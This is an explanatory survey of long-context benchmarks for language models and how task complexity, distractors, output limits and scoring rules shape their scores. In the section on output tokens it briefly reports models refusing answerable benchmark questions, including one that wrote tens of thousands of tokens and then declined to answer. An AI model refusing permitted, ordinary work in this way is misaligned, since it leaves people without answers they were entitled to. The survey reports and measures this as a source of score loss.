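Suppose a cookbook has n recipes. A reader who wants to know how long the plum cake bakes needs only one recipe, however many others there are. Counting the recipes that bake for more than 40 minutes means checking all n. Listing the pairs of recipes with the same baking time means comparing n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

| Question | 100 recipes | 1,000 recipes |
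|---|---|---|
| How long does the plum cake bake? | 1 relevant recipe | 1 relevant recipe |
| How many recipes bake for more than 40 minutes? | 100 recipes to check | 1,000 recipes to check |
| Which pairs of recipes have the same baking time? | 4,950 pairs to compare | 499,500 pairs to compare |

So a book ten times as long requires no more evidence for the first question, ten times as many checks for the second, and about a hundred times as many comparisons for the third. Scores on the last two can fall even if length itself doesn't make the model read less accurately. For example, a model that reads each recipe correctly 99.9% of the time, regardless of the book's length, will read every recipe correctly in 90% of books with 100 recipes but in only 37% of books with 1,000.

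Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, classify tasks by this growth. They hypothesise that a model's effective context length depends on the task, and that models fail at shorter lengths on more complex tasks. They tested GPT-5 on a needle test, on a counting task from *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025), and on OOLONG-Pairs, their own variant that asks for pairs. GPT-5 found the needle almost every time, according to *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which reproduced part of the study. GPT-5 scored 44.0 on the counting task at 131,000 tokens and 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs at 32,000.

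The length of the answer may also explain the near-zero score. The questions in this dataset average 39 tokens, so an input of 32,000 tokens holds about 800 of them, which form some 320,000 pairs. If 1% of the pairs qualify, the model has to list 3,200. At ten tokens per pair, the answer would be as long as the input. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) allowed one of its systems 131,072 output tokens per call on this task and 4,096 on the others.

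The amount of work also depends on the method. In a recursive language model, the input stays in a programming environment, and the model writes code to inspect it, split it up and send pieces to further model calls. This raised GPT-5's score from 44.0 to 56.0 on the counting task and from 0.1 to 58.0 on OOLONG-Pairs. A version that could write code but not call other models scored 36.0 on counting, less than GPT-5 alone, but 43.9 on pairs. Once a program has a label for each item, it can assemble the pairs without any more reading, so the model need not make the comparisons itself, even when their number grows a hundredfold.

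### Counting across a whole input

Bertsch and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built OOLONG to test whether models can combine many small judgements. In its synthetic part, the input is a long list of short texts, such as phone messages, each with a date and a user number. The model might have to count the spam messages, identify which of several users sent the most, or determine whether spam became more common after a certain date. The messages aren't labelled as spam or not spam, so the model has to classify them itself.

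The researchers removed any text that two modest models both mislabelled, to keep the individual decisions easy. They generated inputs at every power of two from about 1,000 to 4 million tokens, with 400 test questions at each length.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 70.6 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 84.5 | 76.1 | 61.2 | 46.4 |
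| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 69.8 | 56.8 | 36.6 | 25.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 62.8 | 55.7 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 54.0 | 47.3 | 35.3 | 23.1 |

GPT-5 lost 39 points between the shortest and longest inputs in the table, but the number of texts to judge also grew sixteenfold. To find out which part of the task was difficult, Bertsch and colleagues gave four models the correct label next to each text. Scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gains were not consistently larger on longer inputs. Accumulated labelling mistakes therefore explain little of the decline. The models mainly had difficulty picking out the relevant texts and adding them up.

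The scoring rule makes the decline steeper than it would otherwise be. For a numerical answer, the score depends on the absolute error:

score = 100 × 0.75^|correct count − model's count|

If the correct count is 50 and the model answers 49, it scores 75. If the input is ten times as long, so that the correct count is 500, and the model answers 490, it scores about 6, even though it is off by 2% both times. SpaceDigest, the hotel review task in ZeroSCROLLS, avoids this problem by asking for a percentage.

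*Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) gives evidence that the amount of work matters even when no model has to read a long input. Its system divides a document among agents that each handle at most 8,000 tokens, but errors in labelling the texts and merging the results still compound as the document grows. According to the paper, leading models had not yet saturated the synthetic part of OOLONG in October 2026.

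### Arithmetic problems from computation graphs

In OOLONG, a longer list always means more counting. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GSM-∞*, introduced a generator of school arithmetic problems, also called GSM-Infinite, with separate settings for the number of operations and the amount of irrelevant text. The program first draws a computation graph. Each node is a quantity, and an arrow leads from one quantity to another that depends on it. The program then turns the graph into sentences. A very small graph might produce these:

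- A tomato costs 1 dollar.
- An egg costs twice as much as a tomato.
- A loaf costs 1 dollar more than an egg.

If the question asks for the price of the loaf, the program follows the arrows backwards to find the quantities the answer depends on. It then counts the operations, here one multiplication and one addition. Harder versions leave some operations unstated. For example, a problem may give the number of lions and monkeys in a zoo and ask for the total number of animals, without saying that the total is a sum.

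To lengthen a problem, the program adds quantities that depend on the existing ones but aren't needed for the answer, such as "A lemon costs 3 dollars more than an egg." None of the added arrows leads back to a quantity in the solution, because an arrow from the lemon to the loaf, for example, would make the lemon part of the solution. Most of the added arrows start directly from quantities in the solution, which makes the irrelevant sentences resemble the relevant ones. Zhou and colleagues call the irrelevant sentences noise, and the search programs they tried could not separate them from the relevant ones.

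Without noise, accuracy fell as the number of operations increased. On the hardest problem type, GPT-4o first dropped below 50% at 18 operations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 26, o3-mini at 70 and DeepSeek-R1 at 100. Most problems in GSM8K, the collection that inspired the test, need three or four operations. The curves typically start near 100%, drop steeply and flatten out near zero. The risk of error per operation evidently rises as problems grow, because a constant, independent risk would make accuracy fall fastest at the start. Length may contribute, because problems with more operations also need more sentences.

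To compare lengths, Zhou and colleagues calculated the area under each model's curve. They added up the model's accuracy, in percentage points, at each number of operations, starting at two and stopping when accuracy fell below 5%. A model that solved every problem with up to 20 operations and none with more would score about 1,900. The table gives the average area over three problem types.

| Model | No noise | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | Share left at 32,000 |
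|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3,606 | 935 | 477 | 314 | 9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2,842 | 1,182 | 896 | 813 | 29% |
| Mistral Large | 2,508 | 914 | 564 | 319 | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2,187 | 927 | 682 | 564 | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,542 | 479 | 395 | 356 | 23% |

Without noise, DeepSeek-V3 scored more than twice as high as Llama-3.1-70B, but at 32,000 tokens it scored lower. A model's score on short arithmetic problems therefore did not predict its score on the longer versions. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores themselves are out of date.

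The operations are the same with and without noise, so the selection term that affects natural documents is absent. But every added sentence is a distractor, so the decline is not purely an effect of length. Most of the loss came in the step from no noise to 8,000 tokens, which adds length and also introduces distractors for the first time. In that step, DeepSeek-V3 lost 74% of its score and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 58%.

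### Three settings for one logic puzzle

Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2025), in *CogniLoad*, object that GSM-Infinite's settings for noise and difficulty are not independent of task length. Their own test uses puzzles about people whose clothes, location and other attributes keep changing. A tiny example might start with Brent in green socks and purple gloves and Anthony in purple socks and blue gloves. Two statements follow, which the model has to apply in order:

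1. The people wearing green socks put on yellow gloves.
2. The people wearing purple socks put on red gloves.

If the question is about Brent's gloves, the answer is yellow. The first statement is a relevant update because it changes Brent, and the second is a distractor because it changes only Anthony. The generator has three settings:

- The difficulty, d, sets the number of attributes, the number of people (at least two), and the maximum number of conditions and changes in a statement. It ranges from 1 to 10.
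- The number of statements, N, is 20, 50, 100 or 250.
- The needle share is the percentage of statements that change the person in the question. It ranges from 5% to 95%.

These settings make 140 combinations. Kaiser and colleagues tested 22 reasoning models, 13 on 100 puzzles per combination (14,000 in total) and nine on 10 per combination (1,400). The table gives accuracy by number of statements, averaged over the other two settings. The last column shows how many attempts at N = 250 failed because they reached the limit of 32,000 tokens for input and output together.

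| Model | N = 20 | N = 50 | N = 100 | N = 250 | Reached the limit at N = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 98% | 96% | 76% | 9% |
| o3 | 99% | 98% | 94% | 68% | 7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 93% | 84% | 44% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 87% | 56% | 27% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 55% | 38% | 26% | Under 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 82% | 21% | 77% |

Only GPT-5 and o3 stayed above 50% at N = 250. Gemini 2.5 Pro's low score is weak evidence of poor logic, because the model reached the limit in 268 of 350 attempts. It was right in 72 of the 82 attempts it finished (88%), compared with 84% for GPT-5. The puzzles Gemini finished were probably easier than average, but a higher limit might well have put it above 50% too.

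Kaiser and colleagues call N the dominant source of difficulty. GPT-5 lost 24 points and Qwen3-32B lost 56 between the lowest and highest values of N, compared with 18 and 48 between the lowest and highest values of d. N had a larger effect over the tested ranges, but the difference is modest, and d could have had the larger effect if its range had been wider.

Most models did worst when about 25% to 50% of the statements were relevant (the needle share) and better towards either extreme. GPT-5 scored 97% at the lowest share, 89% at its weakest point and 91% at the highest. A likely reason is that a low share leaves few updates to apply and a high share leaves few distractors to reject, while a share in the middle requires plenty of both. The pattern is clear in puzzles with 20 statements and largely disappears in those with 250. Some models do not follow it, including o3, whose score did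 not recover at high shares.

### Why the number of statements is not pure length

A longer CogniLoad puzzle normally contains more relevant updates as well as more text. Their number is N multiplied by the needle share, rounded to a whole number:

| Statements | 10% relevant | 50% relevant | 90% relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 20 | 2 | 10 | 18 |
| N = 50 | 5 | 25 | 45 |
| N = 100 | 10 | 50 | 90 |
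| N = 250 | 25 | 125 | 225 |

When 50% of the N statements are relevant updates, the model has to apply 10 updates at N = 20 and 125 at N = 250. Each update can depend on the ones before it, so the chain of steps, which Qin and colleagues call reasoning depth, grows too. Keeping the number of relevant updates fixed as N grows requires lowering their share. In Kaiser and colleagues' puzzles, N = 20 at 50% and N = 100 at 10% both have 10 relevant updates, and N = 50 at 50% and N = 250 at 10% both have 25.

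These matched settings suggest that N affects accuracy even when the number of relevant updates stays the same. At N = 250, most models' accuracy barely changes with the needle share, so they score about as low with 25 relevant updates as with 225. GPT-5 averages 98% at N = 50 and 76% at N = 250, so its accuracy probably drops by about 20 points between the two lengths when both puzzles have 25 relevant updates.

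Even this loss isn't purely an effect of length, because each distractor also adds a check. Before skipping the statement about purple socks, a model must check which socks Brent is wearing at that point, since an earlier statement may have changed them. A puzzle with 250 statements therefore requires 250 checks, even if few of the statements are relevant. Padding the puzzle with a passage from a detective novel would lengthen it without adding checks.

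The difficulty setting has the opposite problem, because raising d also adds text. Each statement has one condition and one change when d is 1 but averages 5.5 of each when d is 10, and the list of starting attributes gets longer too. Part of the loss that Kaiser and colleagues attribute to difficulty may come from the longer input.

They fitted a regression to each model's results:

probability of a correct answer = σ(b₀ + b₁ × d + b₂ × log₁₀ N + b₃ × share + b₄ × share²)

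The squared term allows for the U shape, and it significantly improved the fit for 18 of the 22 models. Kaiser and colleagues used the regression to calculate how many statements a model can handle before its expected accuracy falls to 50%, with the other settings at their averages. They got 383 for GPT-5, 357 for o3 and 54 for Qwen3-32B, though the GPT-5 and o3 figures are projections beyond the longest puzzles in the test. The regression has no term for interactions between the settings, so it can't show whether increasing N lowers accuracy more when d is high. They leave that question to later work.

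### More work in the same number of tokens

Jain and Velingker kept the input at about 128,000 tokens and changed what the model had to do with it. In the main task of their PredicateLongBench, the input is a list of about 26,000 random eight-letter strings, and the model must find the only five consecutive strings that are in alphabetical order. With ordinary words, the target might be "ant, bee, cat, dog, elk". The program that generates the lists plants one such sequence in each and breaks up any others that occur by chance. Each version of the task has 100 lists.

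Jain and Velingker used shorter strings to fit 60,000 words into the same number of tokens, and GPT-5.4's accuracy dropped from 92% to 10%. Token count therefore cannot explain the drop. The longer list requires 2.3 times as many comparisons between neighbouring words. It also leaves less room to reason about each word, because GPT-5.4 could write up to 128,000 tokens, or about five per word in the original lists and two per word in the longer ones. A benchmark that reports only the token count would list the two versions as equally long.

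Another comparison used lists from the same program and changed only the question. When the task was to find the longest alphabetical sequence instead of a sequence of five words, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 97% to 23% and GPT-5.4 from 62% to 12%. The answer was still the planted sequence of five words, but a model could no longer stop when it found them, because it had to check the rest of the list for a longer sequence.

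The arrangement of similar text had an even larger effect. Jain and Velingker added eight decoys, each an alphabetical sequence with two words swapped, such as "ant, cat, bee, dog, elk". They scattered the decoys through the list in one version and placed them close to the target in the other.

| Model and source of words | No decoys | Scattered decoys | Clustered decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, random strings | 97% | 1% | 98% |
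| GPT-5.4, random strings | 62% | 0% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, random strings | 43% | 2% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, real documents | 61% | 49% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4, real documents | 36% | 36% | 68% |

The decoys and the words on either side of them make up about 0.2% of the list, so they hardly affect its length. Scattering the decoys reduced every model's score to almost zero on random strings, and clustering them restored or improved the scores. Jain and Velingker suggest that a cluster forms a distinctive region that models can find quickly and then examine closely. If so, clustered decoys also give a clue to the target's location. That would explain why Opus did much better on real documents with clustered decoys (93%) than with none (61%).

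Scattered decoys lowered scores far less in word lists from real documents, where Opus lost 12 points and GPT-5.4 lost none. The two sets of lists differ in several ways, since the documents varied in length, up to 365,000 tokens, and the target sequences had six to ten words instead of five. Even so, the drop from 97% to 1% clearly depends on the artificial material and does not show how much similar passages would lower a model's scores on ordinary text.

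### Running out of output tokens

Most services limit how much output a model can produce, and its reasoning counts toward that limit. Longer or harder tasks usually need more reasoning, so a model may reach the limit before it answers. The test then records a failure that looks the same as a wrong answer.

Running out of output tokens was the main cause of failure in PredicateLongBench. GPT-5.4 found the alphabetical sequence in 62% of the lists with a limit of 16,000 output tokens, and in 92% with a limit of 128,000. That 30-point difference reflects the output limit, not the length of the input or the difficulty of the question. With scattered decoys, however, raising the limit barely improved GPT-5.4's score. A higher limit did not always help Claude Opus 4.6 either. Jain and Velingker reran five questions on which it had used up 16,000 tokens, this time allowing 64,000. It ran out again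 on some, and on others it wrote 50,000 to 60,000 tokens and then refused to answer.

OOLONG has the same problem on its longest inputs. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no answer to 64% of the questions, although the input filled only a quarter of its context window. Gemini 3 Pro gave no answer to 45% of the questions at that length but only 12% at 512,000 tokens, and its score rose slightly as a result. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that Gemini 3 Pro handles the longer inputs better.

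Google's service returns nothing if a model exceeds the limit while reasoning. Other services return the unfinished text, and Bertsch and colleagues scored the last answer they could find in it. So the same failure could earn points for one company's model but not for another's.

DeepSeek-R1 scored below the random baseline on one part of OOLONG, even at 8,000 tokens. In a sample of its attempts, 56% contained no answer. It usually tried to label every text, and about a quarter of the sample included reasoning about whether the task was possible. On OOLONG's other part, which asks about dice rolls and spells in transcripts of a role-playing show, it scored 47.9 at 55,000 tokens, so input length alone does not explain its low score on the first part.

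Some models openly refuse to answer questions, which lowers their scores. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the OOLONG questions and answered 44.5% of those correctly, while the newer GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% but answered 52.8% of those correctly. GPT-5.2's lower overall score reflects its refusals, although it may also have attempted easier questions. Refusals also reversed the expected result on one of the simpler PredicateLongBench tasks, in which the model must find five neighbouring words that each contain certain letters. Opus scored 87% when asked for any such sequence and 99% when asked for all of them, which should be harder. All of its failures on the first version were refusals.

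Raising the limit removes some of these failures but may not remove them all. Zhou and colleagues found that strong models wrote such long solutions to the easiest problems that accuracy collapsed at output limits of about 4,000 tokens. They redesigned those problems rather than raising the limit. It helps to report unfinished answers and refusals separately from wrong answers, as Kaiser and colleagues do.

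Output limits do not fully explain declining scores. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev, a model that can only choose among set options and so never writes a long answer. Its accuracy on BABILong and on a multiple-choice version of NoLiMa still fell as inputs grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

### How independent length and complexity can be

A researcher can make any problem longer by adding irrelevant text, but can't make every problem shorter. A puzzle with 125 relevant updates doesn't fit into 20 statements, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their most complex problems need longer inputs. Most tasks therefore can't be tested at every combination of complexity and length, because their most complex problems have no short version. When a model fails on one of these problems, the input always has at least a certain length.

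Where the combinations exist, a test yields a separate length effect for each level of complexity. Zhou and colleagues report sharper declines with longer inputs, so a single figure for the length effect would not show how much it varies with complexity. The length effect also depends on how complexity is defined. In CogniLoad, a researcher can hold either the number of relevant updates or their share of the statements constant as N grows, but not both. Keeping the number constant means distractors make up more of the puzzle, while keeping the share constant means there are more updates to apply.

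The cleanest comparisons change the question and keep the text the same. Jain and Velingker, for example, asked for the longest sequence instead of one with five words. Such comparisons show that complexity can lower scores a great deal at a fixed length, but they can't measure the effect of length. Measuring that still requires adding text that doesn't add work to the task.

The precise control comes from leaving out much of what makes real documents hard. The puzzles have explicit rules and one correct answer per question, and they require no outside knowledge. Kaiser and colleagues note that CogniLoad covers only step-by-step deduction. Someone reading a contract or a meeting transcript also has to decide what is relevant, interpret vague wording, and notice when a later passage changes the meaning of an earlier one. Many of the artificial tasks are also ones nobody would give a language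 model without letting it run code. For example, a few lines of code can find five words in alphabetical order in a list of any length.

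## Adjustable tests built from real text, and whether generated tests predict real use

Arithmetic problems and sorted word lists give researchers precise control, but they look little like the contracts, articles and novels that people give to language models. Several benchmarks try to keep some of that control with more realistic text by mixing real articles together, inventing biographies, or calculating answers from data about real documents. More control still usually means less realistic text, and each design loses something different. These losses matter less if models that do well on artificial tests also do well on realistic ones.

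### Real articles at a chosen length

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, rebuilt tasks from LongBench and other benchmarks so that they could set the input length. To test a question about one article at 128,000 tokens, a program takes these steps:

1. It picks a real article that comes with a question and an answer.
2. It adds randomly chosen articles from similar datasets until the input is just under 128,000 tokens.
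3. It shuffles the articles.
4. It adds the question and an instruction that names the passage the question is about.

Yang and colleagues ran a padding experiment with natural questions. In the plum cake example, the recipe would appear among dozens of other articles instead of chapters of one detective novel. They chose padding of the same kind as the needed article because people often give a model several documents at once. They also drop any question that a model answers well without the article.

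The method works even for summaries, because the model summarises only one article, and the other articles around it don't change the right summary. However, a 128,000-token input consists of many separate texts rather than one long document, so no question depends on a plot or an argument that develops over the whole input. One of the eight tasks also gets harder with length, because the model has to count the distinct articles, and a longer input has more articles to compare.

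*LV-Eval* (2024) offers question answering in two languages at five lengths, from 16,000 to 256,000 words. It replaces keywords and phrases so that models cannot rely on memorised answers, and inserts "confusing facts" that a model could mistake for the evidence. These facts make the test harder, so a low score on a long input may come from them rather than the length.

### A score relative to short inputs

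A model that is very good at short tasks can have the best average on a long-context benchmark even if it handles length badly. Yang and colleagues therefore propose a measure called LongScore, which compares a model with itself. They first calculate a base score from three short lengths:

base score = (S(2,000) + S(4,000) + S(6,000)) / 3

LongScore at length L is then the relative change from that base:

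LongScore = (S(L) − base score) / base score

Suppose model A falls from a base score of 90 to 63 on long inputs, and model B falls from 60 to 54. A's LongScore is (63 − 90)/90, or −30%, and B's is (54 − 60)/60, or −10%. A still answers more questions correctly on long inputs, but it loses a larger share of its base score. Someone choosing a model for long documents should prefer A, while a developer comparing how well designs handle length would look at B.

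The same reversal occurs in the results for eight open models, five of which appear here.

| Model | Base score | Average score, 8,000 to 128,000 tokens | Average LongScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67.5 | 52.6 | −22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 40.8 | −31.1% |
| Phi-3-medium | 57.4 | 43.3 | −24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0 | 36.4 | −17.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.7 | 20.5 | −28.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B ranks sixth of the eight models by average score but first by LongScore. Qwen2.5-14B drops from third to seventh. Its stated window is only 32,000 tokens, which the researchers extended with YaRN, so its steep decline is not surprising.

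Ratios like LongScore can mislead when scores are close to guessing. On a four-option test, guessing scores 25%. The two invented models below have the same LongScore, but only one has lost all its ability to do the task.

| Model | Short inputs | Long inputs | LongScore | Share of the margin over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 90% | 75% | −16.7% | 23% |
| D | 30% | 25% | −16.7% | 100% |

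Subtracting 25 from every score before dividing would reveal the difference, but it would leave model D with a base score of only 5 points. A random error of 2 points in its long score would then change the result by 40 percentage points. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that LongScore fluctuates when a model's base score is low.

Scores near 100% cause the opposite problem. Two models that answer every short question correctly have the same base score, even if one could have answered much harder questions. If only the weaker model fails on the long version, LongScore counts the whole difference as an effect of length, although general ability may explain part of it.

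Yang and colleagues see it as an advantage that LongScore widens the gaps between models. They compare two methods of extending a model's window, NTK and PI, which averaged 15.8 and 13.9 points on long inputs. Their LongScores are −18.4% and −27.7%, a gap of 9 points instead of 2. But LongScore expresses the change as a percentage of the base score, which is about 19 for both methods, so it multiplies every difference by about five, including differences due to chance. The raw scores are more informative here, because they show that PI scored slightly higher than NTK at every length except the longest, where PI fell to 0.4 and NTK scored 12.9.

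### Invented biographies

LongBioBench comes from a different team, which presented it in *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*. Yang and colleagues set three requirements for a better test:

- Coherent context: the evidence should fit in with the surrounding text, so that a model cannot find it just because it looks out of place.
- Controllable settings: researchers should be able to change one property at a time and add new tasks.
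- Sound scoring: a program should be able to check every answer, and no model should know the answers from training.

They meet these requirements with fictional biographies. A program invents a person's name, birth date, birthplace, hobby, university, subject and city of work, and writes six sentences such as "The hobby of Andrew Xavier Jimenez is radio-controlled model collecting." A biography takes about 105 tokens, so a 2,000-token input describes about 15 people and a 128,000-token input describes about 1,250.

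The simplest question asks for one fact about one person. Harder versions ask for facts about several people, vary the wording, or use biographies written in the first person, with the name only at the beginning. Reasoning tasks ask for the difference between two people's ages, or give someone's birthplace only as "the same as" another person's. The remaining tasks test whether a model cites the right biography and indicates when the answer is missing.

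Nearly all of the 18 models scored almost perfectly at 2,000 tokens, except on one deliberately hard task, so low base scores are rarely a problem. Scores then fell on almost every task as the input grew. GPT-4o and two Qwen models still averaged over 85% on tasks that require finding facts, but no model averaged more than 66.5% on reasoning tasks. Models that could retrieve several facts often failed to combine them.

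The exception is a task that asks for any two people whose ages differ by a given number of years. A longer input should make this task easier because it contains more correct answers. The program draws birth dates evenly from a 52-year range, so about 2.5% of all pairs are, for example, 18 years apart. With 13 people, about two of the 78 pairs qualify, compared with about 23,000 of the more than 900,000 pairs with 1,348 people. Even so, no model got more than 30% right at 128,000 tokens. The models evidently had trouble planning the search, since almost any systematic method would soon have found a pair.

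To test the first requirement, Yang and colleagues kept the relevant biographies but replaced all the others with Paul Graham's essays. With the essays, Qwen2.5-7B-1M scored 7.9 points higher on simple retrieval and up to 88.9 points higher on harder versions. They conclude that models use the break between essay and biography as a shortcut. But the replacement also removed the other people's hobbies and birthplaces, which could be mistaken for the answer. In a separate experiment, the same model's accuracy fell sharply when more of the other biographies mentioned the kind of fact the question asked about, so some of the gap probably comes from the missing distractors.

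The type of fact also matters, since several models found birth dates more reliably than hobbies or universities. Many needle tests use a number as the hidden fact, which may be one reason models do so well on them.

LongBioBench gives up variety for control. The text is coherent, but 1,250 biographies with the same six sentences are closer to a database than to anything people read for information. Each added biography is also a possible distractor, so the scores do not isolate the effect of length.

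### Answers calculated from data about real documents

A researcher can also leave the documents as they are and generate only the questions. For *SciTrek*, Li, Gurung and colleagues (2025) combined articles from a collection of 662 scientific papers into inputs of 64,000 to one million tokens. For each input, they built a database of the articles' titles, authors and references. A program fills in query templates written in SQL, a language for searching databases, and runs the queries to get the answers. A language model then turns each query into an ordinary question, such as how many references the articles with exactly two authors have. To check the wording, the model translates the question back into SQL, and the researchers keep the question only if both queries give the same result.

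This method can produce as many questions as a researcher wants about real articles, but the questions take more work to answer as the input gets longer. Between 64,000 and one million tokens, the average number of articles grows from 4.2 to 46.3, and the average answer grows from 6 words to 64. To show how much this extra work matters, Li and colleagues also gave models the database tables instead of the articles, which shortened the input to about 2,000 tokens on average. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched exactly.

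| Model and input | 64,000-token articles | 128,000 | 512,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, articles | 61.0 | 46.5 | – | – |
| o4-mini, database tables | 95.2 | 87.8 | 79.4 | 72.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, articles | 41.7 | 26.0 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, database tables | 91.7 | 83.5 | 55.4 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4.1, articles | 21.1 | 11.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.1, database tables | 69.3 | 53.8 | 24.8 | 16.1 |

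The tables show roughly how models score on the long-document questions when the input is short, which natural-document benchmarks don't measure. GPT-4.1's score with tables fell by 53 points between the first and last columns, so the questions about larger collections are much harder even without long documents. For o4-mini, doubling the length of the articles from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens lowered the score by 14.5 points, but the score on the matching tables also fell by 7.4 points, so about half of the decline appears without the long text.

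Length also explains only part of the gap between articles and tables. The tables already state how many references each article has, while a model reading the articles has to count them. This extra counting accounts for part of o4-mini's 41-point gap at 128,000 tokens.

SciTrek's questions are often unnatural, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Few people would ask for the word counts of titles, sorted by the number of authors. The questions can also be unclear. For 83% of a sample of 120 questions, at least two of three people working from the tables agreed with the calculated answer.

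*CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that an analyst might really ask about collections of financial, educational and property documents. One question asks for universities with a graduation rate above 90% and fewer than 5,000 undergraduates. Three language models extract the figures from most of the documents, and the researchers discard any document on which the models' answers show no clear majority. A language model then translates each question into SQL, and a database calculates the answer. People checked 2,000 of the extracted records and found very few errors, but that check did not cover the translation into SQL, which could still introduce mistakes.

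The benchmark has 329 questions at each of four lengths, up to 10 million tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 80.2% in the 128,000-token group to 50.7% in the one-million-token group, and MiniMax-M1's fell from 71.0% to 11.6%. As in SciTrek, a longer input contains more documents to check. Lu and colleagues report no scores for models that receive only the extracted figures, so we don't know how much of the drop is due to length alone.

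Their small human study also reflects how the work grows with length. On 12 questions per length, with a limit of 90 minutes each, an expert got 75% right at 128,000 tokens, 50% at one million, and none at four million. Nobody can read several million tokens in 90 minutes, so the last result is weak evidence of how difficult the reasoning is.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy at one million tokens was 17.4% when a search program selected passages for it, compared with 50.7% when it was given the whole collection. The answers depend on figures from many documents, and leaving out a few of them can make an answer wrong. Qin and colleagues likewise found that the evidence for SciTrek and CorpusQA questions covers more of the input and is much more scattered than the evidence for HotpotQA questions.

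### Seven kinds of task at five lengths

*HELMET* covers more kinds of practical work than these benchmarks. It tests seven task categories, each at five lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, but it lengthens them in different ways. The scores below are for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B.

| Task | What a longer input adds | GPT-4o, 8,000 tokens | GPT-4o, 128,000 | Llama, 8,000 | Llama, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
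| Find hidden facts (generated) | Unneeded text or distractors | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 90.7 |
| Answer from Wikipedia passages | Similar passages without the answer | 73.9 | 70.2 | 74.0 | 56.2 |
| Answer with citations | More passages to use and cite | 45.4 | 44.3 | 44.3 | 7.5 |
| Rank search results | More results to compare | 86.9 | 50.0 | 83.5 | 24.5 |
| Answer questions about long documents | More of the document | 41.8 | 59.3 | 31.2 | 56.3 |
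| Summarise long documents | More of the document | 28.3 | 43.2 | 26.1 | 31.6 |
| Learn a task from examples | More examples | 82.6 | 86.3 | 71.6 | 81.4 |
| Average | | 65.5 | 64.8 | 61.5 | 49.7 |

GPT-4o's average barely changes because large gains offset a large loss. Its score on long documents rises by 17.5 points, since the 8,000-token version cuts off most of each novel or script, along with many of the answers. Its score for ranking search results falls by 36.9 points, but there are also many more results to rank. A LongScore based on these averages would combine all of these changes, which makes the figures Yang and colleagues calculated for two Gemini models hard to interpret.

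The questions about Wikipedia passages are closest to a controlled test. The question and the passage with the answer stay the same, and the added passages rank as relevant in a search program but do not contain the answer. GPT-4o's score fell 3.7 points from the shortest version to the longest, and Llama's fell 17.8. Because the added passages resemble the needed one, these losses reflect both length and distraction, as they would when someone gives a model a long list of search results.

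### Do generated tests rank models correctly?

If generated tests put models in the same order as realistic ones, developers could use them as a cheap substitute. To measure this, *HELMET* uses a rank correlation. If n models take two tests and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. For example, if two tests rank five models identically except for one swapped pair of neighbours, the sum of d² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

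For 35 models at 128,000 tokens, no generated task had an average correlation above 0.8 with the realistic categories. The original needle test's correlation did not exceed 0.8 with any category, and RULER's average stayed below 0.85. *HELMET* concludes that simple generated tests are poor predictors of practical performance. That conclusion is somewhat harsh, because with roughly bell-shaped scores, a correlation of 0.8 would put about four in five pairs of models in the right order. Such a test can distinguish a strong model from a weak one but is unreliable for choosing between two nearly equal models.

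Most models scored close to either 100% or zero on the original needle test, so it could not rank models within either group. A RULER task with distracting needles separated the models better. HotpotQA questions with added Wikipedia passages separated them better still, and scores on these questions rose almost linearly with scores on InfiniteBench's questions about novels. *HELMET* recommends the Wikipedia tasks for quick checks during development.

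Some of the realistic categories, particularly citing sources and learning from examples, also correlate weakly with the others. No single test could therefore predict all of them well, whether a program or a person wrote it.

### Needle scores and whole novels

NoCha, the benchmark of true and false claims about recent novels, is often cited as evidence that needle tests overstate what models can do. GPT-4 Turbo found a simple needle every time at 128,000 tokens but judged 40.2% of NoCha's pairs of claims correctly; guessing would score 25%. Command R, an open model, scored 98% on the needle test and less than 25% on NoCha. Karpinska and colleagues also list five models tested on both RULER and NoCha. The last column gives the better result for models tested with two instructions.

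| Model | RULER at 128,000 tokens | NoCha |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94.4 | 48.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 81.2 | 40.2% |
| Command R | 76.0 | 22.5% |
| Command R+ | 63.1 | 17.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 43.3 | 14.5% |

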